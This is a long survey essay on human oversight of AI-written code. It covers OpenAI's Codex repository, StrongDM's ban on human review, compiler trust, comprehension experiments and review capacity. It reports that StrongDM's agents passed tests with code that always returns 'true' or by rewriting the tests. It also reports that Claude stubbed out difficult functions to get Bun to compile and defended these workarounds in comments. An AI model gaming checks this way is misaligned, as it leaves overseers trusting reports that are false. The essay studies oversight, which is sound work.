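XCON, originally called R1, checked customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers and worked out how to arrange the components. It was a commercial success, and it grew because DEC kept introducing new products. *R1 Revisited* (Bachant and McDermott, 1984) describes its growth from fewer than 800 rules around 1980 to about 3,300 some four years later. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year.

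That is roughly 3,100 changed rules a year, or 12 every working day. With 6,200 rules, there are more than 19 million pairs that might affect each other. Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly hard to change. DEC responded by rebuilding XCON with RIME, a method of writing rules that required developers to make the role and order of the rules explicit.

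This bears out part of Weizenbaum's prediction. A large set of rules became difficult for its maintainers to follow, even though each rule was short and people had written all of them. But Weizenbaum underestimated what people can do with a system they only partly understand. XCON did not become immune to change. Its maintainers altered half of it each year while the company depended on it, and they replaced its structure when it got in their way.

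### Whether human code was ever legible

Supporters of explicit code can use this history against the argument from size. If DEC used XCON profitably for years without anyone fully understanding it, then showing that nobody fully understands a large program written by AI proves little.

In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) argued that incomprehensibility depends on who needs to understand a system and for what purpose, and is not a property of the system alone. Clerks who use an airline reservation system every day may find it perfectly clear, while the analysts who have to modify it do not. On this account, "nobody understands the whole program" is too vague to be an objection. An overseer needs to know whether the people who must approve, repair or stop the program understand it well enough to do so.

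The reply is right that people have never normally understood large software completely, so overseers cannot reasonably demand such understanding only when AI writes the code. But if people often lost track of code they had written themselves, explicit code gives less assurance than many people concerned with AI safety have assumed.

Machine-written code may be harder to understand than the hand-written expert systems were. When Clancey wanted the reason for a rule, he could ask medical experts who knew it. When DEC restructured XCON, it still had people who knew the products and the rules. XCON also grew only as fast as its staff could write and revise rules, so at least one person had thought about each change, however briefly. An agent removes that limit, and when its code comes from search, there may be no expert who knows the reason for it.

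AI has some advantages over XCON's developers, who had to reorganise thousands of rules themselves. An agent can restructure a program, write tests for it and document it whenever someone asks. Experiments on readers are needed to find out whether people understand the result any better.

Rosenberg worried mainly about what people do when they depend on a system they cannot understand. They must either do its work themselves or accept its output uncritically, and she thought that those who accept it move from reliance to "unjustified trust". Her objection would be much weaker if people had good reasons to trust the system without understanding how it works.

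## The view that overseers need not read the component

Those who hold the third view would examine the producer of machine-written code, meaning the AI system with its tools and checks, and accept the code once the producer has proved reliable. Passengers similarly board planes without reading the maintenance log, because airlines and manufacturers have a good record and regulators check on both. The producer's reliability would then justify what Rosenberg called "unjustified trust", even if nobody could explain the code.

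The practical motive is that reviewers are short of time. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* gives the example of security teams, which companies staff for the amount of code that people write. When agents multiply that amount, either the queue grows or code ships with too little review, so Anthropic, which sells such agents, wants the checks to run at the agents' pace. The programmer Armin Ronacher agrees that review has become the bottleneck but thinks it "cannot really be automated". One option he describes is to slow the inflow of code, as the open-source project Pi does by automatically closing pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust.

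### OpenAI's experiment

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started with an empty repository and a ban on writing code by hand. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that five months later the repository held about a million lines, all written by the coding agent Codex. The total includes documentation and internal tools as well as the product, a desktop application with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. Three engineers, later seven, had merged some 1,500 pull requests, so the repository grew by an average of roughly 670 lines per pull request. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

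In an April interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that for the first six weeks he was ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers asked what tool or information it lacked and had Codex build or write that first.

The team optimised the repository first for legibility to Codex, by which Lopopolo means that the agent can find and use whatever it needs. Codex cannot see agreements that engineers reach in chat, so the team moved plans, design decisions and a description of the customers into files beside the code. The agent uses a file of about 100 lines to find what it needs. Lopopolo accepts code that does not suit human taste if it is correct, maintainable and legible to later runs of the agent. Short files and written reasons would help human readers too, but he doesn't test whether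 people can follow the result.

### What took the place of reading

The team divided each area of the product into layers, from data types to the user interface, and allowed code to depend on other layers in only one direction. Each area accesses shared functions, such as logging in, through a single interface. Linters, which are programs that scan code, block any change that breaks these rules.

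A reviewer cannot check every pair of parts that might interact, but a linter can rule out most of them without anyone reading the component. This partly answers the argument from size, although a linter cannot check whether the remaining interactions are the right ones.

Other rules came from mistakes, such as a network request without a time limit that caused an alarm. Lopopolo had Codex add the limit and document that every network request must have one. In his London talk *Harness Engineering* (2026), he admitted that he used to fix such faults one at a time and then forget about them, which made him an unreliable reviewer on this point. A linter checks every request in every change, and the team writes its error messages as instructions to the agent for fixing the fault.

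To check the program's behaviour, the team relies on tests and telemetry, which is records of how a program runs. Codex starts a separate copy of the application for each change, operates it through the screen, and reads its logs and timings. An engineer can ask for a start-up time under 800 milliseconds and leave Codex to measure it. When Codex fixes a bug, it can record videos of the failure and the corrected program.

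AI reviewers also examine each change, some for security and others for reliability. At first the coding agent accepted every comment, and some changes never reached a final version. The team then told the reviewers to favour merging, and allowed the coding agent to postpone or reject their comments.

Codex also copied poor patterns it found in the repository. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they replaced most of this work with background agents that look for departures from the team's written principles and propose small corrections.

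Birgitta Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's software website, objects that all these measures serve internal quality and maintainability, and that verification of what the program does is missing. She adds that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her criticism is slightly too strong, because Codex does operate the application and record videos of its repairs. But Lopopolo gives no count of defects or wrong results. His account is good evidence that a team can keep a million lines orderly without reading them all, but much weaker evidence that the program does what it should.

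### Whether people still looked at the changes

In Lopopolo's original post, people may review pull requests but do not have to. By April, he told Latent Space, most human review happened after the merge. He compared himself to the technical lead of 500 engineers, who reads a sample of the code to see where they are struggling. The interviewers' headline, "0% human review", goes further than his account. A person still started each release and approved a brief trial of the application before it went to users.

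Some changes also reached a person before merging. The team had built Symphony, a system that assigns tasks to many agents at once and can pass a finished pull request to an engineer. The engineer either accepts the pull request or sends it back, and if it is sent back, Symphony deletes the work and starts again. Lopopolo wants this to be a "cheap review", and said that he glances at the changed lines and then approves them.

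Lopopolo also said that he had very often lost track of the state of the code. A teammate once replaced the mechanism through which Codex controls the application, and Lopopolo used the new one for about three weeks without noticing. The replacement worked, so on this view he had no need to know. But he would also have missed any flaw that did not show in daily use. The team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to tell each other what has changed.

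At first the engineers did not trust Codex and read its code closely. They sorted their review comments by type and turned them into the documents that the AI reviewers now apply. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a summary of a later interview, they changed their method when a third engineer joined and output rose faster than they could review it. The checks that replaced human review are therefore based largely on earlier review comments, and they cover the mistakes that people had noticed by then.

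Tessl reports that the team's output rose from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week with GPT-5.5. The 3.5 is probably a mistake, because Lopopolo's own post gives 3.5 per day, which would make the increase about fourfold.

Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results apply to repositories without a similar investment in tools, and says nobody yet knows how well such a system stays coherent over years. The product was also new, with no old code to accommodate, and did not need the near-perfect uptime that infrastructure does.

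### A rule against human review

StrongDM, a security software company, went further with two rules for its AI team: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). McCarthy and two colleagues founded the team in July 2025. According to StrongDM's *Factory* site, people should work only on specifying what the software should do and correcting the system that produces it.

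McCarthy's team first relied on ordinary tests, but its agents found ways around them. An agent can pass a narrow test with code that always returns "true", or rewrite the test to match its code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code base. A language model judges how each run went, and the team calculates "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs, so that it could do thousands of runs an hour and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

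Scenarios that the agent cannot access are a real improvement on tests that it can edit. The satisfaction score is less reassuring for security software. If 990 of 1,000 runs go well, the score is 99%, and an overseer who sees only that score cannot tell whether the other ten runs showed a clumsy message or gave a stranger access to a database.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who had seen the team's work before it published anything, found the second rule the most interesting and asked how it could be sensible when language models make such inhuman mistakes. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach reverses the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does, and that regulation is not ready for it. The AI Act's article on oversight, for example, would not prohibit the rule.

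### When people stop reading

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described the move away from reading as a series of steps that he had observed in engineering teams. Rentier Digital's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?*, a blogger's paraphrase of his thread of 17 July 2026, gives them as follows:

- **Step 0:** AI touches nothing important.
- **Step 1:** A person works with one agent and makes every decision.
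- **Step 2:** A person runs five to ten agents in parallel.
- **Step 3:** Agents review each other's work, and a person deals with the exceptions.
- **Step 4:** A person directs more than 1,000 agents by stating goals, and judges outcomes without reading the changes.

Each step also adds safeguards, such as automated review and separate workspaces for the agents. On this scale, OpenAI's team was between steps 3 and 4 in April, and StrongDM's rule belongs to step 4.

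If people stop reading code, they may also lose the reason for keeping it readable. Mark Seemann, whose book is about writing code that fits in the reader's head, considered this possibility on his ploeh blog in July 2026. Programmers avoid long functions, obscure names and duplicated passages because human memory is limited. Duplication, for example, is a problem because a person who corrects one copy may miss the others, but a machine might find and change them all. Seemann imagines a future in which models write in their own language and none of the rules meant for human readers apply.

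He offers this as a thought experiment and does not endorse it. He adds that models may also have limits, so their code could still become hard for them to change, and by then people might be unable to help. OpenAI's experience gives this some support, since Codex spread bad patterns until the team imposed uniform rules. At least some tidiness therefore helps the agent too, but nothing guarantees that the kind of tidiness that helps an agent will continue to resemble the kind that helps a person.

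### The comparison with compilers

Programmers rely on compilers to translate their code into machine instructions, and they rarely read those instructions. If a coding agent is a kind of compiler that accepts English, reading its output may come to seem just as unnecessary.

Symphony comes closest to this. OpenAI distributes it mainly as a written specification from which a user's own agent builds the program. To prepare the specification, Lopopolo's team had one agent describe the existing program, a second build a new version from the description alone, and a third compare the two and correct the description. They repeated this until an agent could reliably reproduce the program from the specification.

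As the comparison with compilers shows, people can reasonably trust a tool without reading its output or first having a proof that the tool is correct. The most widely used C compilers have no overall proof of correctness, but programmers trust them because millions of people have used them to compile very different programs and reported the faults.

A compiler's task is much better defined, though. The C language has a written standard, so when a compiled program misbehaves, people can usually tell whether the compiler or the programmer was at fault. The standard leaves some cases undefined, but a request in English leaves far more open. "Keep the room near 20 degrees" fits a thermostat with one threshold as well as one with two, but only the second keeps the boiler from switching on and off too often. Rentier Digital describes an owner who kept the accounts of several websites strictly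 separate but never wrote the rule down. Claude Code completed a task using the wrong account. A compiler could not make a comparable mistake, because it does not choose how to achieve the programmer's purpose.

A compiler also normally produces the same output from the same source code if its version and settings are unchanged, so its developers can reproduce a fault and correct it for everyone. A language model may write a different program each time it receives the same request. The finished program is as repeatable as any other, but a good result with one program is weaker evidence that the next will work well.

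The model that writes the code also changes, as it did when Lopopolo's team moved through successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3 was less likely to wait for slow operations, so the team had to rework the build system to finish in under a minute. New compilers also behave differently, but their developers can use the language standard to determine which differences are errors.

The grounds for trust are even stronger for CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its output preserves the behaviour of the source program. Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) describes CompCert and its proof, which covers most of the compiler. Researchers at the University of Utah later tested C compilers with Csmith, a generator of random programs, and in 2011 reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They found no wrong output from the parts of CompCert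 that the proof covered. No such proof exists for a coding agent, although an agent can supply proofs about a particular program.

Compilers also illustrate the risk of trusting producers. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed how a compiler could insert a secret password into the program that checks users' logins. The compiler would also insert the code that does this into new versions of itself, so neither program's source code would show anything wrong. People who trust a compiler's output therefore rely on whoever made the compiler. If they trust a coding agent's output, they also rely on training that nobody can inspect line by line.

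### Reliability as a ground for trust

Philosophers had discussed this kind of trust when writing about computer simulations. Paul Humphreys, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that matters to the knowledge it yields. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. OpenAI's repository is epistemically opaque to its engineers. The claim that large machine-written systems are beyond human understanding is close to the claim that they are essentially opaque.

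Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), accept that simulations are opaque and argue that people may still be justified in believing the results. They adapt reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing how the retina works. For simulations, Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable. None requires following every step of the computation, and three of the four have a counterpart in the development of OpenAI's application:

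| Source of evidence | For a simulation | For OpenAI's application |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements | Linters, tests and trial runs, with checks that Codex itself wrote |
| Robustness analysis | The result persists when the model's assumptions change | No direct counterpart; for Symphony, a second agent rebuilt the program from its specification |
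| History of successes and failures | Similar simulations have worked or failed before | Several months of use, without a published count of defects |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists build the models and judge the results | Engineers write down what good code looks like and approve each release |

OpenAI's case most needs strengthening on the first row. Weather measurements are independent of the forecasting program, but Codex wrote both the application and its tests. StrongDM's separate scenarios are closer to an independent measurement, though a language model still judges the outcome.

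A producer's reliability also depends on the task. Codex might be very dependable at adding screens to a desktop application and much less so at deciding who may open a database, so an overseer has to choose which track record applies to the component under review. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. It matters most for components unlike anything the producer has written before, including the new solutions that make automated search attractive.

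A process can also produce true beliefs most of the time and still fail too often to be safe. If one pull request in 1,000 contained a serious fault that passed every check, a team of seven people who each merged 70 pull requests a week would merge such a fault about every two weeks. Five months of satisfied users would not rule out that rate if the faults appeared only under rare conditions.

The need for expert knowledge limits how far people can withdraw. Lopopolo's engineers could tell Codex what good code looks like because they had spent years writing and reviewing it. A team that follows StrongDM's rule can use this knowledge while it has people who learned it elsewhere, but the rule removes one of the main ways their successors would gain it.

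## Whether people understand machine-written code when they read it

StrongDM's ban on human review would do little harm if people learned little from reading machine-written code. Several experiments have measured how well people understand such code. People generally understood a program less well after an AI had written most of it for them than after doing more of the work themselves. However, developers extended unfamiliar code about as easily when it had been written with AI assistance as when it had been written without it.

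### Mostly beginner's Python

Readers cannot follow a line of code that uses parts of the language they do not know. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2026) examines how often coding agents use such parts. The researchers collected 5,027 Python files from pull requests that Copilot, Cursor or Devin wrote and popular open-source projects accepted. They ran pycefr, a program that sorts Python constructs into six levels modeled on the European scale for foreign languages. An if statement is at A1, the beginner's level. A metaclass, which changes how Python creates classes, is at C2, the level of mastery.

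Pycefr could process only 3,441 of the files. Just over 90% of the constructs in them were at the two basic levels, and 0.38% were at the highest level. Human code was similar. In 39 projects that both agents and people had contributed to, basic constructs made up more than 88% of what each group wrote.

In 79 pull requests, however, agents added between 8 and 339 constructs from the top two levels, usually while building a feature or fixing a bug. Temkulkiat and colleagues advise maintainers to consider this when assigning reviewers.

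The figures may make agents' code look simpler than it is, because the sample contains only changes that maintainers accepted. The sample also leaves out Claude Code and Codex, whose work the researchers could not reliably tell apart from the developers' own. More importantly, familiar constructs can combine into behaviour that is hard to predict, as in the thermostat that adjusts its own thresholds. The analysis is therefore good evidence that people can read agents' code line by line, but it doesn't show whether they can predict or explain what the code does.

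### Hidden errors in short methods

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether 35 students, academics and professional developers understood short Java methods by hiding errors in them and counting how many the participants found. Each participant wrote one method by hand, produced another with the help of a language model, and read only the task description for a third. The methods removed a line break from the end of a text, converted percentages into grades, and calculated invoices.

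The experimenter then made small changes to all three methods, such as replacing a plus with a minus or reversing a condition, and asked the participant to find them. Participants did not know about this task in advance.

| | Wrote it by hand | Generated it with a model | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
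| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants therefore found about 11% more errors in code they had written than in code they had generated, and finished about 20% sooner. On average, they needed about 15 minutes to produce a method with the model and 25 minutes without it, so generating the code saved ten minutes and later lost them half a minute. In tasks this small, the errors they missed matter more than the time.

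Memory explained part of the difference. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. This advantage would probably fade within weeks, and an overseer who had not worked on the code would not have it.

The model, Qwen3-32B, was also weak by current standards, and the researchers ran it on their own computers with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. In ten trial runs, it never solved the grading task on the first attempt from the description alone. Participants may have learned something by repairing its code. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model could leave them less to repair but could also write code closer to what they expected.

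The results for unseen code are the most relevant to outside overseers. Participants missed a third of the errors in a single method, even though they had a description of what it should do and knew that it contained errors. After adjusting for experience and other differences, the researchers estimated that participants took 87 seconds to find each error in unseen code and 33 seconds in their own.

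The experiment was not designed to compare machine-written code with human-written code, so this gap does not show that machine-written code is harder for people new to it to understand. A model had written the unseen version for two of the tasks, and the unseen version for the other came from a widely used software library. One participant said that human-written code was easier to understand, but a model had generated the unseen method they gave as an example.

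### Students and their agents

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves.

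The students then answered 12 questions about their own programs. Some tested recall, such as which of two equivalent snippets was in their code. For others, the students saw a snippet and had to say what it was for or how changing it would affect the page. Agent users had built more accurate pages in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on these questions, which researchers usually call a large effect.

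Agent users did worse on both kinds of recall question and on questions about purpose, but not clearly worse on questions about the effect of a change. This suggests they could still work out what a snippet did while looking at it, but were less able to explain its purpose. But each student answered only about three questions on the effect of a change, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

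Next, the students had to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The students who had used the agent did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the agent users having better code to build on but understanding it less. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the code each student started with, the agent users did worse.

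Seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, which was still below the chatbot group's average. Six students who let changes through by sending another prompt answered 62% correctly. This gap may not be due to reviewing, because the first group had also done better on an earlier test of web programming, and accepting a file does not prove that a student read it.

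Among the 27 agent users, those with shorter JavaScript files understood their programs better. This could be a reason for agents to write less code, but half the questions tested memory, and a short file is easier to remember. Students who understood more may also have asked the agent for less. The same analysis linked fewer comments to better understanding, although some students said that comments helped them see where to add new features. The researchers call these results exploratory.

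### What developers learn on the way

An overseer also needs general skills, such as knowing how a software library behaves and where it tends to go wrong. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire these skills when an AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library for running several activities at once. None had used Trio before. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant for explanations or complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

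The group with the assistant was not significantly faster, and it scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. Shen and Tamkin give this difference as 17%, although it is closer to 15% of the total. The gap was smallest in reading code and largest in debugging, probably because programmers without the assistant had met more errors and had to fix them. This is a problem for oversight because a reviewer who can read code but cannot diagnose its faults may approve code that does not work.

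Everyone in the trial took the same quiz on the library's concepts, so the quiz only indirectly tested whether they understood the code they had just written. But Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen's work through a fellowship, described the trial as testing whether AI made people less likely to understand that code.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others who had it write the code, but then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to establish the size of the effect, but other studies found similar patterns. Oertel and colleagues found that participants who had kept more of the model's lines took longer to find each error. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao and Haque, 2025) reports that participants who repeatedly inspected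 and revised the code understood it better.

Qiao and Haque's main result was milder than those of the other experiments. Students who worked on an existing program performed better with GitHub Copilot, but understood the program only about as well as they did without it. Oertel and colleagues report that the study had 15 participants, and also cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 participants understood code about equally well with and without AI. Studies this small can miss a real difference, but the results suggest that AI harms understanding most when it writes nearly everything and people do not question it.

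### Code handed to a stranger

The best evidence that machine help does no harm comes from an experiment in which different people wrote and read the code. For *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting programs to 75 other developers, who had to extend them without AI.

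These developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. The differences in time, test coverage and an automated code-quality score were not statistically significant. If AI assistance had made the code much harder to understand, they should have taken noticeably longer to extend it.

The result rules out a large slowdown from AI-assisted code but not a moderate one. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect. They had 75, and the plausible range for the effect ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. Many participants also worked with interruptions, so the researchers often had to rely on their own estimates of the time.

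The participants used the tools of late 2024, mostly Copilot and ChatGPT, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The median AI-assisted solution added 123 lines, compared with 166 without AI. One participant pushed the AI as far as possible and submitted 10,788 new lines, most of them comments, tests and a styling library. This program received the second-highest quality score in the first phase. The score is an average over files, so a program can score well even if it contains more code than anyone has time to read.

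### Lost intent

Practitioners often complain that code from an agent comes without reasons, since no person decided why it should be the way it is. This might make it harder to judge, because reviewers must work out what the code was meant to do before they can tell whether it does it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report this complaint in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They used a language model to sort the claims in 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory of code review from those claims, largely by hand. According to the theory, having to work out the code's purpose makes reviewers slower, less effective even when they pay full attention, and less willing to do the work.

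For example, a reviewer who knows why the thermostat has two thresholds can ask whether the gap between them is wide enough. A reviewer who doesn't know the reason can check only that the heating switches on and off at the stated temperatures.

Naur's account of programming predicts the same difficulty, and Balepur's agent users scored lower on questions about purpose, which fits the account. The experiment by Borg and colleagues seems to count against it but is not a fair test, because the developers in the second phase were extending a stranger's program in both cases. Those who received human-written code therefore also lacked much of the author's reasoning. Losing the author's intent should matter most where reviewers could normally ask the author, as in an ordinary team.

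Agarwal and colleagues describe their theory as proposed but not validated. It draws on opinions, some of which may come from language models or from companies that sell review tools. An obvious remedy is to keep the plans and design decisions with the code, as OpenAI's team did, but none of these experiments tested whether such a record helps people new to a program understand it better.

### Faults that look right

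Another explanation is the kind of mistake a language model makes. Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that programmers make mistakes in many ways, such as forgetting a case or misunderstanding a requirement, and that a colleague who thinks differently will often notice them. A language model, however, produces the most probable continuation of a text, so its code tends to look correct even when it is wrong.

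Spinellis adds that people who did not understand a program used to find this out when they failed to change it. Someone who approves an agent's change after it has passed automated tests gets no such warning. She must judge her own understanding, and psychologists have found that people do this badly. In one well-known study, students overestimated how well they could explain how a sewing machine or a can opener works.

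The experiments support his point about the missing warning. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, all the students compared here used the agent. Students with little web programming experience submitted pages as accurate as the more experienced students did, but understood their own pages less well. A teacher or manager who saw only the finished pages could not have told the two groups apart.

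These studies give less support to the idea that people don't notice when they fail to understand code. In Balepur's study, agent users reported understanding their code less well than chatbot users did, and students' ratings of their own understanding partly matched their scores. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants who rated their understanding higher also found errors faster, although 18 of the 33 who gave ratings rated their written and generated code the same. People may know they haven't understood the code and carry on anyway. Ten participants in Oertel's experiment admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and Balepur's students still preferred the agent.

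None of the experiments tested Spinellis's central claim, that a model's own faults are harder to spot than a person's. Oertel and colleagues planted the same kinds of error in every version, so their results cannot show whether the faults models make on their own are harder to spot. But the analysis of Python constructs fits his premise, since it found that agents' code looks much like ordinary human code.

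Reviewers can also adapt. Agarwal and colleagues found that some practitioners approve polished code too quickly, while others distrust it and read every line. If most reviewers became like the second group, they would spend more time on plausible faults but might still catch them. It is unclear how many could keep this up.

### What an outside overseer would face

Most of these participants had directed the writing of the code. They knew what they had asked for, had seen some of the failures along the way, and answered questions about the code on the same day. An auditor who receives a finished system has none of these advantages. The participants closest to her position searched for errors in methods they had not seen before or extended strangers' programs. But they worked on a single method or a small web application, and nobody asked them to decide whether the program was safe to use.

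It is unclear how these results would carry over to a large system. An auditor may have more time, better tools and colleagues to consult, but she must also find faults that depend on several distant parts of the program. Missing a third of the errors in one method is worrying, but it does not show how many an experienced team would miss in 50,000 lines.

An experiment could narrow this gap by having outsiders review one of two versions of the same system. Researchers could choose a private program of about that size that people wrote before coding agents existed, and have an agent build another version from its specification, much as OpenAI's agents rebuilt Symphony. The program should be private because a model may have seen a public one in training. Experienced engineers who had worked on neither version would each receive one at random, without being told who wrote it, and would have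 two days to decide whether it was ready for use.

Some copies would contain serious faults. The faults should include real mistakes by people and by agents as well as planted ones, so that the experiment also tests Spinellis's claim. Half the engineers working on each version would receive a record of the reasons behind its design. The researchers would note each decision to approve or reject, and would also ask the engineers to say what particular lines do, predict the output for new inputs without running the program, and explain where it would fail.

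If the engineers did equally badly with both versions, the size of the system would explain their difficulty better than who wrote it. If they did worse with the agent's version only when they lacked the design record, the likely cause would be not knowing the intent behind the code, a problem developers could address.

Such an experiment would be expensive. With the 128 participants that Borg and colleagues had aimed for, the review alone would take 256 working days. Most university researchers couldn't pay for that, but a large AI company easily could.

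## Whether human review can keep pace with the volume

An engineer with two days to judge 50,000 lines, as in the experiment proposed above, would have to read more than 3,000 lines an hour. Careful reviewers read about a tenth of that. Even if people can understand machine-written code, there may be too few of them to read it all.

### How many readers it would take

The number of readers a project needs follows from three figures:

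```
readers = lines ÷ (lines read per hour × hours per reader)
```

The reading rate is the hardest of these to estimate. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which presents data from a company that sells review tools, advises against reviewing more than 200 to 400 lines at once, because reviewers found far fewer defects per line in larger changes. Conley, a developer blogging about what appears to be the same study, reports that people who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects, while those who read more than 450 found fewer than average in 87% of cases. Some of the fast reviewers may have found fewer defects because their code was cleaner. Still, 400 lines an hour is a reasonable upper limit for careful reading, and someone who spends an hour on a 200-line change reads at half that rate.

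The most extreme published case is Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The table compares his project with OpenAI's million-line repository. It assumes that people read for eight hours a day, on all 11 days for Bun and on weekdays for OpenAI.

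| | Lines | Time | Readers at 400 lines an hour | Readers at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, original Zig code | 535,496 | 11 days | 15 | 30 |
| Bun, lines added by the translation | 1,009,272 | 11 days | 29 | 57 |
| OpenAI's repository | about 1,000,000 | 5 months | 3 | 6 |

The Zig figure leaves out comments, and the figure for added lines may not. By July the Rust code came to about 780,000 lines.

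These are low estimates. Conley reports that reviewers became much less effective after about an hour, so hardly anyone could read carefully for eight hours. OpenAI's figure also leaves out lines that agents wrote and later replaced. Even so, three to six full-time readers would have taken up most of a team that grew from three engineers to seven.

At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of Bun a minute. Keeping up would have taken 195 people, each reading 400 lines an hour. Reading the result once afterwards would have taken three engineers about five months, compared with the year Sumner estimates they would have needed to translate Bun by hand. A company that insisted on reading everything would therefore still save time by using AI, but it would lose much of the gain.

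### What Sumner checked instead

Since Sumner could not read a million lines in 11 days, he mostly checked the process that produced them. He and Claude first wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. One copy of Claude then translated each file, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change, without the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

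When a fault kept coming back, Sumner changed the instructions rather than the code. At one point, Claude got files to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, and defended its workarounds in long comments. Sumner told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours. He merged the translation once it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which include more than a million individual checks. He also read "a lot of the code" alongside the original, but doesn't say how much.

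The translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has fixed. Reading the code would probably have caught some of them and missed others. One faulty line added a file to a list inside a check. The line looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust removes this kind of check, and any code inside it, from the version that users receive, so the file never reached the list. Someone comparing the original with the translation could easily have approved that line. Another fault came from a placeholder number Claude used, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The comment above it called the number a stand-in, so a careful reader would probably have noticed.

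Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Willison found the Rust version already running inside Claude Code, which is installed on millions of devices. But few projects are as easy to check, and a team that has agents write a new program starts without the advantages this team had. The old program showed what the new one should do, and the tests already existed. The team also knew the design, and Sumner writes that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code. The programmers had what Naur called the theory of the program before Claude started.

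### One company over 28 months

The best evidence on ordinary work is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 2.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

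Review changed a great deal over the same period:

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If people still reviewed 89% of pull requests in early 2025, the number they reviewed more than doubled, while the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

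The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This pattern suggests that reviewers had limited attention and handled the extra demand by approving quickly, though an approval without comment may still follow a careful reading.

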